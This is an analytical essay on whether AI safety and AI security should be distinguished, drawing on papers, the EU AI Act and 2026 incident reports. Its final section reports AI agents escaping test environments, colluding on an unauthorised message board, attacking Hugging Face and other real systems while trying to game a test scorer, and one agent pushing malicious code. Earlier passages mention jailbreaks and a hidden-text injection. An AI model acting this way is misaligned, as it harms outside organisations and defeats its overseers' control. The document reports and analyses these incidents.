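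John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, had the opposite complaint about the same summit. According to Fearnley and Habli, he thought its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Both critics had a point. The summit's documents were broad, and a discussion paper for it even listed bias and disruption to labour markets. Tasioulas was describing this manifest concept of safety. Ahmed's criticism was closer to the operative concept, since the institutes that followed spent most of their effort on a few severe risks.

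Ahmed is right that a narrow meaning of "safety" involves a choice of values, but so does a broad one, as the funder and the auditor found. That choice doesn't have to be a bad one, as long as the government admits to it. The government does more damage when it uses the general word "safety" for a short list and lets the public assume the list is complete.

Fearnley and Habli ask researchers and policymakers to state openly what they mean by safety. The British ministry did this fairly well in 2023. Its list of what safety covered included bias, so critics could see in 2025 exactly what the government had removed.

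## The case for separating AI safety from AI security

A government that defines safety openly still has to decide whether the word covers deliberate harm, as it did in the Bletchley Declaration. Some computer scientists, safety engineers and lawyers would rather keep safety and security separate. They argue that accidents and attacks need different tests and defences, and that an official who uses one word for both may assume that a product tested for one has been tested for both.

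### Intent as the dividing line

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three researchers at Ohio State University, set out the fullest version of this position in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They accept that a broad meaning of "safety" can be useful in public discussion, but they think it makes matching a danger with the right remedy harder. The international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio uses a broad meaning and treats malicious use as a safety risk. Lin, Sun and Shroff also point out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a founding paper of the field, dealt with accidents and treated security as a neighbouring subject.

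Under their definition, an AI system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. It is secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem consists of an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. The defender tries to keep the asset confidential, intact and available. In a hospital, a thief who copies patient records breaches confidentiality, a saboteur who alters the scans used to train a diagnostic model damages the model's integrity, and an extortionist who floods the server with traffic makes the model unavailable to doctors.

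AI safety and AI security differ in whether someone intends the harm, as in the older engineering distinction between faults and adversaries. A hospital whose model misreads an X-ray has a safety problem if the image was flawed, and a security problem if someone tampered with the training data. Safety in this sense covers harms as different as bias and human extinction, but only when no one causes them deliberately.

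An analogy with secure communication shows why the cause matters. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, telling him to pay £120. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. In this simplified example, it is the sum of the digits, 3. If noise turns the 1 into a 7, Bob receives £720 with a checksum of 3. He adds the digits, gets 9, and knows something went wrong.

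Eve, who wants to steal the money, changes the amount to £720 and the checksum to 9. Bob's sum now matches, so he pays. A more elaborate checksum wouldn't stop her, because anyone who knows the method can recalculate it. Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, a tag calculated from the message and a secret key that only they know. Eve can still change the amount, but she can't produce a matching tag.

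Lin and colleagues divide research on AI in the same way, comparing safety to the work of a building's structural engineers and security to the work of its guards. Safety research includes making a model follow human intentions, keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions, explaining its decisions, reducing bias and making sure that people can shut it down. Security research includes resisting inputs designed to fool the model, protecting training data from tampering, preventing theft, controlling access and checking suppliers. A building needs both a sound foundation and locks, so they want organisations to manage both kinds of risk together, even though the research is different.

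Engineers in other industries have already developed separate bodies of knowledge on safety and security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang, Zeng et al., 2024) notes that NIST tells people working on AI safety to learn from transport and healthcare, and refers people working on AI security to its own cybersecurity framework. A funder or regulator that knows which problem it has can therefore find people who have dealt with something similar.

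### What a failure rate does not measure

The tests can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company wants its chatbot to refuse harmful requests, with a target of no more than one failure in 10,000. It tests the chatbot on requests drawn at random from a large collection. If the chatbot refuses all of about 30,000 independent requests, the company can be 95 percent confident that it has met the target.

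Now suppose that the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and that someone makes 10,000 independent tries. The chance that the safeguard holds on any one try is 0.9999. The chance that it holds on all of them is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63 percent.

The company could reduce the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, cutting the attacker's chance to about 10 percent. But he could restore it to 63 percent by making 100,000 tries, which a computer program can automate.

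The calculation also overstates the safeguard's strength because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance each time. If he can feel a click when a single dial is right, he can solve the dials one by one in at most 40 tries. A chatbot can give similar clues. An attacker may notice that it refuses less firmly when he writes in another language or pretends to be a novelist, keep that change, and try another.

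The 63 percent chance of at least one failure does not depend on bad intentions. It would be the same if 10,000 honest people each sent one request from the same collection. But the failure would then occur on a random request and might do little damage. The attacker chooses the request he cares about, and his inputs need not resemble anything in the company's collection.

A tester therefore can't use a rate to measure how well a system resists attack. She can instead give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and access, and report how much effort they needed. The British institute's anthrax test worked this way, and an ordinary sample of questions would probably have missed the weakness it found. This difference in testing is the best reason for keeping safety and security apart, because it holds whatever the two are called.

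### Four cases

The table applies the framework to four cases. The last column gives a test that would be likely to reveal the problem in advance.

| Case | Who meant to cause it? | Classification | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car misreads a road sign in fog | Nobody | Safety | Drive in many kinds of weather and count the errors |
| A car misreads a sign that someone altered to fool it | The person who altered it | Security | Pay people to design misleading signs |
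| A thief copies a model's weights | The thief | Security | Pay people to try to break in |
| A user obtains instructions for a weapon | The user, if he plans to use them | Disputed | Ask directly, then attack the safeguards |

A developer can't substitute one of the car tests for the other, because thousands of hours of driving in fog may never produce the pattern of stickers that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, and an expert in such stickers may know nothing about fog. The theft of the model is also easy to classify, as a security problem, although it harms nobody outside the company until the thief uses or sells the model.

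The fourth case divides people who agree on the other three. In their summary of risks from chatbots, Lin and colleagues call it a safety problem when a model generates inherently harmful instructions, and a security problem when a user gets past the model's filters with a jailbreak. By that division, safety has failed if a terrorist asks plainly for a recipe and receives it, but security has failed if he has to trick the model first. His intent is the same both times, so something other than intent must separate the two situations.

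Part of the trouble is that safety is defined as protecting people, and security as protecting the AI system. The terrorist doesn't damage the system or steal its weights or data, and his victims may never have used it. People who focus on the victims will probably call this a safety problem, as the governments did at Bletchley, while those who focus on the defeated safeguard will call it a security problem.

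It is also unclear whose intention counts. The user wanted the recipe, but the developer did not want the model to provide it, so the harm is unintended from the developer's point of view.

### The missing risk thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute use "safety" as engineers of power plants and aircraft do, to mean preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. By that definition, the weapon recipe would not count as a safety hazard. They regard misuse as a real problem, but one already familiar from nuclear technology and computer crime. Testing for misuse does not measure how often a system will fail at its intended job.

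Khlaaf and Myers West's main complaint is that AI companies and AI safety organisations have adopted the language of safety engineering but not its risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which somebody has to act. They trace the idea to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to a yearly risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000, comparable to the risks of everyday life, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million.

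Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate risks and public institutions should decide how much risk the public must accept, because that decision also depends on people's values. Some people, for example, consider it worse to disable one person for a year than to disable 365 people for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same.

Industrial safety standards express such decisions as numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when needed. At the lowest level, it may fail 1 to 10 percent of the time. At the highest, it may fail between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 times. The hypothetical chatbot safeguard, which fails 1 time in 10,000, would be on the edge of the highest level. A patient attacker would still probably get through, so a rating for faults can't replace a test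 against attacks.

An engineer who writes a safety case starts from an existing threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the safety case to help set the threshold. A company that does this both chooses the threshold and judges whether it has met it. Other AI developers propose to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they do not define catastrophe or say what probability of one would be acceptable.

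Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about armed forces buying these systems. A military official responsible for managing risk knows what a safety case normally contains. If a supplier offers something else under that name, the official may approve a system that nobody has shown to be fit for its task. The tests AI companies run are often general ones, such as puzzles, while aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. A high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model can translate an intercepted phone call accurately enough for someone to choose a target based on it.

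Khlaaf and Myers West write that Israeli forces in Gaza used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models were known to be poor at Arabic. They also criticise the US defence department for moving from a task force on evaluating these models to a new unit for rapid experiments with them. The US Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operational use.

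These examples show that armed forces used systems before anyone had properly tested them, but they don't show that the changed meaning of "safety" was the reason. Khlaaf and Myers West don't identify any officer who approved a system because he misunderstood a safety case. An army at war has other reasons to hurry, and so does a government that fears China, as Khlaaf and Myers West say.

They have better evidence that the word "safety" has lost some of its older meaning. In Paris, JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and then said that reliable power plants would help to win the AI future. Such plants are among the main achievements of safety engineering, but Vance could praise them while mocking safety because his audience had come to associate AI safety with speculation about future machines.

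Their proposed remedy suits some dangers better than others. An army can test how often a model mistranslates a phone call, and a government can decide what error rate is tolerable. Nobody can calculate the yearly probability that a new model will help someone create a pandemic, because there is no record of such events. Tests of dangerous capabilities are still worth running. Khlaaf and Myers West agree that these tests can be useful if done systematically, but object to presenting the results as proof that a system is safe to use.

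Khlaaf (2025) applied the argument to Britain in a statement for AI Now on the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. She took the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks, such as adversaries extracting sensitive data from a model. But she warned that officials acting "under the banner of security" might examine such systems superficially and approve them before they were ready. She asked for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry, to the same standard as other safety-critical systems.

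Her warning goes beyond what the government had announced. Peter Kyle said the institute and the laboratory would assess the scientific abilities of AI models, which is different from approving a targeting system. Still, the new name makes the confusion she describes more likely. If a minister says the AI Security Institute has tested a model, a listener could reasonably assume the model is secure enough for the army, when the institute may only have measured whether it can help someone make a weapon.

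Khlaaf and Myers West do not want governments to put security ahead of safety, because a failure in one can cause a failure in the other. They also disagree with Lin and colleagues, who include alignment and the risk of extinction under safety. Khlaaf and Myers West regard alignment as a different subject and extinction as speculation. The two groups agree only that vague terms help people pass off one kind of evidence as another.

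### Separate duties in the AI Act

Vague terms can also cause legal mistakes. *For Policy's Sake*, an online post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, argues that regulators often treat safety and security as one subject and so misplace their requirements. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results (Article 13) and to have human oversight (Article 14). An employer could encrypt all its data and keep out every hacker, and its managers might still not know why the system rejected an applicant.

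Only part of Article 15 concerns security, though the lawyer describes it as the Act's core set of security duties. In the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires developers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. An example would be a hiring tool that scores the same CV at 82 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses, which would include an applicant hiding white text in a CV to make the tool rank it first.

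Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish the two paragraphs much as Lin and colleagues separate safety from security. "Robustness" in paragraph 4 concerns unintentional causes, and "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5 concerns intentional ones. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) also lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attack as separate sources of risk.

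The choice of term can affect what a company has to do. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a passage from the Act's preamble that lets some developers prove they meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with another EU regulation, on the security of digital products. These developers must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness. A manager who uses "security" for the whole of Article 15 might obtain the cybersecurity paperwork and think the company had met all the article's requirements, even if the tool still gave the same CV different scores.

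The difference could matter even more for the most advanced general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act gives developers of these models a duty of cybersecurity but no matching duty of robustness. The cybersecurity duty would therefore cover jailbreaks only if they count as attacks on security, and Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit better there than under robustness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, uses "robustness" for a high-risk system's resistance to people who deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. A developer could use this disagreement to argue that the cybersecurity duty doesn't cover jailbreaks, but the developer would still have to reduce large-scale risks under other parts of the Act.

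The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also keeps the terms apart. Signatories make one commitment on "safety mitigations" and another on "security mitigations", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* reported in July 2025 that the security duties are meant to prevent the theft of models and their unauthorised release or access. Lin and colleagues describe security more broadly, including resistance to jailbreaks as well.

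The legal argument is a good reason to define each term within a law and use it consistently, but it gives no reason to divide the work between two authorities. Both commitments are in one chapter of the code, and the same AI Office enforces the Act's rules for all general-purpose models.

### Where intent fails

Intent is a useful distinction in court, where a judge can hear evidence about it. An engineer often doesn't know the intent behind a failure and doesn't need to. If a car misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it, the engineer has to make the same repair whether someone put the sticker there to cause a crash or to advertise a band.

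Accidental leaks are also hard to classify. If an employee puts a model's weights in a public folder by mistake, the leak is not an intentional attack and has not yet harmed anyone. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, it therefore seems to be neither a safety nor a security problem, although any company would call its security team. Nolte and colleagues treat accidental leaks as a cybersecurity problem. They criticise the AI Act for artificially splitting a concept that an earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, had kept whole.

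Someone with innocent intentions can also behave like an attacker. A patient in severe pain asks a chatbot how many tablets he can take. It tells him to see a doctor, so he rephrases the question, says he is a nurse, and keeps trying until he gets a dangerously high number. Lin and colleagues would presumably call this a safety failure, since he means no harm to anyone. But he found the weakness by learning from each refusal and trying again, and a test on random questions could easily have missed it.

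The hardest case to classify is an AI system that pursues a goal its developer did not want. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety because no person intended the harm. But a capable system may look for ways around restrictions that block it, as an intruder would. The security tasks listed in *For Policy's Sake* include preventing an AI agent from copying itself out of its developer's control. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made this a practical question.

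Testers could classify dangers by whether the source searches for weaknesses and adapts to the defences, rather than by intent. Fog does neither, so a failure rate from many foggy drives is informative. The thief, the patient and the misaligned system all do both, so testers have to look for the worst case in each. This division keeps the strongest part of the argument for separation, the need for different tests, without requiring anyone to guess what a user was thinking or whether a machine can intend anything.

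It fits the law less well, because Article 15(5) refers to unauthorised third parties and the patient is a customer using the chatbot as the company allows. A company could give his case to the team that tests for attacks and still report it to the regulator as a failure of robustness.

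## The case for handling safety and security together

The team that tests for attacks will learn of the patient's case only if the first people to hear about it pass it on. Many engineers who accept that safety and security are different subjects therefore want one organisation to manage both. For AI, the fullest argument is in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, which Xiangyu Qi and 24 other researchers published in 2024. An official who hears "AI safety" may not know whether it includes attacks, so the researchers ask governments and companies to state explicitly that their work covers the goals of both fields, without having to settle the definitions first.

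American research funding shows how a subject can be neglected when safety and security are handled separately. The National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the military's research agency, funded that research in a separate programme. This division works while both programmes have money, but a government that copied only the National Science Foundation's programme could wrongly believe it had dealt with attacks.

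### What each field overlooks

Qi and colleagues also associate safety with accidents that harm people and security with attacks on the system, but they acknowledge a grey area between the two. For example, some users provoke a chatbot for fun, as they did in 2016 with Microsoft's Tay, which soon began posting racist messages.

The two fields also state their problems differently. Let L(d, x) be the harm that a design d causes when it receives an input x. A safety researcher usually looks for the design with the lowest average harm over the inputs people are likely to send. A security researcher looks for the design with the lowest harm on the worst input an attacker could choose:

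Safety: minimise over d the average of L(d, x)

Security: minimise over d the maximum of L(d, x)

Engineers in older industries have tools for each calculation. A fault tree is a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one, and an attack tree does the same for the steps of an attack. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2021) that the two diagrams look alike but treat probabilities differently. Suppose either of two independent faults can stop a hospital's booking system, and their yearly chances are 10 and 20 percent. The fault tree gives the chance that at least one occurs, which is 10 + 20 − 2 = 28 percent. If the same figures are an attacker's chances of success by two different routes, the attack tree gives 20 percent, assuming the attacker takes the better route.

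Some engineers put faults and attacks into one diagram as if they were the same kind of event. This lets them keep using their existing software, but Kolb and colleagues warn that such a diagram can't show where a safety measure weakens security or a security measure weakens safety. An organisation that manages both therefore still has reason to keep them distinct in its analysis.

A team trained in only safety or only security tends to miss what specialists in the other would notice. Security specialists may reject a simple safeguard, such as a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies a picture as AI-generated), because a determined attacker could defeat it. A skilled forger can often remove a watermark, but most people who share such pictures won't try, so it still informs many viewers. Qi and colleagues think legislators make the opposite mistake when they write watermarking rules suited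 to ordinary use and expect them to stop forgers too.

Safety specialists may overlook attackers. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. A word count is weak evidence, since a company can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. Medical devices are a better example. American manufacturers were already required to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they also considered hackers. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

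### Two readings of a jailbreak

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when someone gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Suppose a tester obtains bomb-making instructions, but an expert finds them vague and impractical. A safety researcher may conclude that little has gone wrong, because the instructions would not help anyone build a bomb. The relevant measure is what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

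A security researcher counts the same result as a failure because the safeguard didn't hold as the developer intended, regardless of what the model produced. Qi and colleagues defend this view because it prepares developers for more capable models. Next year, the same weakness may release a working recipe instead of nonsense.

A developer needs to track both how often its safeguards are bypassed and how much harm the resulting answers could do. In a hypothetical example, testers get past a chatbot's safeguards 40 times. An expert finds that 38 of the answers add nothing to an encyclopaedia and two would help a poisoner. If the developer considered only harm, it would block those two answers and leave the weakness that let all 40 through. When its next model knows more chemistry, that weakness might release 15 dangerous answers. But if the developer counted only bypasses, it would treat a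 rude limerick as seriously as a poison recipe and might fix the limerick first.

Real tests produce too many bypasses to treat them all alike. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also report that attacks now succeed less often, but still fairly often.

Qi and colleagues argue that a safeguard can fail against a determined attacker and still prevent much accidental harm, in reply to critics who sometimes cite successful attacks as proof that safeguards are useless. For example, a chatbot that normally refuses to recommend a dangerous dose protects the many people who ask once and accept the answer.

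The difference may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes, while one that followed best practice might escape liability if a user deliberately defeated its safeguards. But there is no settled standard for how strong those safeguards should be. A judge would need evidence about the harm and the quality of the safeguards.

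### How each depends on the other

An attack can make a safe system dangerous. Karanikas (2018) describes this problem in chemical plants, where a computer virus that corrupts the control system can endanger workers and the public. An AI system that controlled such a plant could also endanger people, even after years of reliable operation, if an intruder changed its temperature readings.

Safety failures can also help attackers. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a burglar who sets off a fire alarm so that a door unlocks. An unreliable AI system can create openings too. If a coding assistant often tells programmers to install a software package that doesn't exist, a criminal who notices the error can publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it. Correcting this ordinary reliability problem would also stop the attack.

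In a survey for *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), the 95 safety professionals who answered questions about how safety and security relate generally agreed that safety depends on security, but reached no clear consensus on whether security depends on safety. They also said that they rarely worked with security colleagues when setting a system's requirements or checking the finished system. The examples of the burglar and the coding assistant suggest that security teams are also worse off for this lack of collaboration.

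One measure can sometimes serve both safety and security. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) points out that a message with an authentication code, which detects tampering, no longer needs a checksum, because the code also detects accidental errors. Safety and security teams that didn't consult each other would add both the code and a checksum.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data can have a similar double benefit. A model that never learned how to modify a virus is less likely to explain the process to either a curious student or a terrorist. Bengio and colleagues call such filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, although developers find it expensive and hard to do accurately with very large datasets.

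### A door that must lock and unlock

Safety and security can also conflict. An emergency exit should let people escape a fire easily, but it should also keep burglars out. If they worked separately, a safety engineer would leave the door unlocked and a security engineer would lock it.

In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525* explains that the crew had a code for the keypad outside the cockpit, but the pilot inside had to confirm a request to open the door. This rule, meant to keep hijackers out, also prevented the captain from getting back in.

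AI developers face a version of this conflict when they train a model to resist attacks. Qi and colleagues cite studies in which such training made models less accurate on ordinary inputs. A self-driving car trained to recognise altered road signs, for example, may become slightly worse at recognising normal ones.

A harder case is a service that people depend on. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency. One night, monitoring software warns that an intruder may be changing the rankings. The manager can leave the system running, switch it off and have staff rank the calls, or keep it on but have staff check every ranking. The table gives invented figures for how many patients would suffer serious harm that night.

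| Response | If the warning is false | If the warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system running | 0 | 20 |
| Switch it off | 4 | 4 |
| Keep it on and check every ranking | 1 | 5 |

If only one warning in 50 has been true in the past, keeping the system running harms the fewest patients on average (20 ÷ 50, or 0.4). Someone who looked only at the worst case would switch it off, because that would harm at most four patients. Each choice follows from one field's method.

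Both choices would be bad as fixed rules. If the service always switched the system off, an attacker could disrupt the service just by triggering the warning. If the service relied on the record of past warnings, the attacker could send dozens of false ones first to make the real one look harmless.

Checking every ranking is the best choice on average if the chance that the warning is true is between about 6 and 75 percent, so a manager who can't estimate that chance well may sensibly choose it. But this is possible only if somebody has already trained enough staff and built a way to check the rankings. Whoever plans for it has to consider both the fault and the intruder.

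In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis base their methods for resolving such conflicts on defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no single layer has to be perfect. For example, an emergency exit can open from the inside and sound an alarm, with a guard nearby. The extra layers cost money, and they reduce the conflict but don't always remove it, since a reinforced cockpit door, for instance, still has to be either open or shut.

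### Misuse under the heading of safety

Bengio and colleagues show that people can distinguish safety from security and still work on them together. They define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and a secure system as one that resists technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. By these definitions, using a working chatbot for fraud is a safety problem, while stealing its code is a security problem. They define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when users deliberately try to make a system act harmfully, so jailbreaks count as safety problems too.

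Their 2026 report groups risks into malicious use (cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices). The systemic effects can occur even when nobody misuses a system and nothing malfunctions, so they fit the glossary's definition of safety poorly.

Whether to combine safety with security is a separate decision from how many harms to study. The report's 2026 edition covers both misuse and malfunctions, but it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment, which the 2025 edition had included. The narrower scope let it concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, and it was meant to complement the work of other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel, that look at wider concerns.

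The chipmaker NVIDIA divides safety from security differently in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which covers AI systems that can act on their own. The framework puts bias, harmful content and invented facts under safety, and misuse under security. But it also examines security problems in terms of their effect on users' safety. Fraud committed with a chatbot would fall under security in NVIDIA's framework and under safety in the international report, but both would cover it.

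Professional AI testers described a similar overlap in February 2025, soon after Britain renamed its institute. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against rigidly separating problems of bias from problems of content. He also feared that people would come to see safety as censorship, when it includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which organises security testing by outside hackers, noted that some British safety work, such as preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, seemed to be continuing under the new name.

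Both men work for companies that sell security services, so they may gain if customers buy safety and security together. But Axios also reported that researchers and ethical hackers had already begun to include safety concerns in their security tests. They did so without agreement on what "safety" and "security" meant.

### Whether the richer side would absorb the other

An organisation that handles both safety and security usually has one budget and one person in charge, and the better-funded side may gradually take over. *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* notes that managing both involves power relations between departments as well as technical trade-offs. A department with 80 staff and the minister's attention will probably win most disagreements with a department of ten.

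Other industries give some support to this fear. Clements and StJohn-Green, in *Safety Versus Security*, write that the nuclear industry's "Safety-First" culture can obscure how security differs from safety. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) criticises earlier methods of combining the two for concentrating on safety and discarding much of the information about security. Safety dominated in these cases, but security would be more likely to dominate at an AI institute that has "security" in its name and recruits from the intelligence agencies.

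Experts also disagree about which field should contain the other. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), an attack is one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can often include threat analysis. Qi and colleagues found that some people in security define AI safety as part of AI security. Either arrangement could work in principle, but people in the contained field would have to explain their work in the other field's terms.

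The objection is strong against merging the teams, but weaker against putting them in one organisation. A minister can also cut the budget of a separate safety office, and the security office might then carry on without knowing what it was missing. The advantage of a separate office is that outsiders can see its budget. A joint organisation could offer the same by publishing how many staff and how much money it gives to each subject. With such figures, anyone could have checked Ian Hogarth's claim that the UK institute had focused on security from the start.

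### What joint management requires

The SSAF method keeps the safety and security assessments independent but requires the two teams to exchange results at agreed "synchronisation points". An AI company could set one before each release and another after each serious incident. If the security team changed a safeguard, the safety team would have to retest the system before the public used it.

Both teams would also need to see the same incident reports. A report could begin with what happened and who was or might have been harmed, and leave the cause open until both teams had read it. Otherwise, whoever fills in the form decides which team learns of the problem, often before anyone knows whether there was an attacker. Some details would have to stay restricted. Qi and colleagues note that American officials found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear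 security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in America's own defences. A company could give both teams the full report and publish a shorter one.

Someone must also have the authority to settle conflicts, preferably someone who leads neither team. At the ambulance service, this person would decide in advance when staff should start checking rankings and when they should switch the system off, so that a night manager would not have to settle an argument between two departments. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* proposes giving safety hazards priority over attacks that would not have catastrophic effects. That rule would settle many ordinary disputes, such as whether to delay a brake repair while engineers fix a minor data leak, but not the ambulance case, where patients could die under either choice.

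The safety and security tests themselves should stay separate. Suppose a company retrains a medical chatbot to resist attacks. Before the retraining, skilled attackers given a week each succeeded in 30 of 200 attempts. Now they succeed in 5 of 200. But the chatbot also refuses 9 percent of nurses' legitimate questions, up from 2 percent. A single combined score would probably show a large improvement. With separate results and a limit for each, the person responsible for resolving conflicts between safety and security can see that refusals have increased and send the chatbot back for more work.

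Academics and institutions often recommend that high-risk organisations bring safety and security together. *Two sides of the same coin* (Glesner, Geysmans and Turcanu, 2022), a study of such organisations, cites recent research suggesting that the two can still diverge in daily practice, even where the written policies have much in common. An outside auditor should therefore ask for an example of a conflict that the organisation has settled, including what each team wanted and who made the decision.

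## What AI agents' break-ins in 2026 show about the distinction

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked the computers of outside organisations without any person directing them to. These incidents are hard to classify as a matter of either safety or security. Lin and colleagues propose that intent separates the two, which would make harm that nobody intended a safety problem. But the organisations that were attacked had to deal with a cyberattack, which is ordinarily a security problem.

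### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. While OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, they left their closed environment and reached the internet. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that no employee had directed or supervised the intrusion, and that none knew about it for several days.

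Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study the risks of AI, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack.

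Investigators found that some of the test problems were impossible to solve, and that the agents were looking for ways to make the automatic scorer accept cheating. The attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Early reports had instead said that the agents were after the test answers. Many agents wrote in their messages that Hugging Face was outside the test, and nearly all of those took part in the attack anyway. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* puts the number of attackers at 688.

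The investigation's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. OpenAI limited the investigation to one week, although its agents had been getting into systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also had far too many messages to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-ins, to analyze them. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the model's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators noticed no lies in it, but they were not confident that they would have caught one.

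### Anthropic and the British institute

In the last week of July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). A contractor had supplied the test environment, and a configuration mistake left it open to the internet. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it had some reason to treat the targets as part of the exercise.

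The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking after noting that it had reached real systems. Mythos 5 noted that its attack would be real, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far.

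The UK institute had a similar problem that same week and ended the tests after noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*.

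The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what a criminal might achieve with such a model, so the agents had not escaped from anything. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the institute also had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. The institute is still unsure how far the agents were treating the exercise as fiction.

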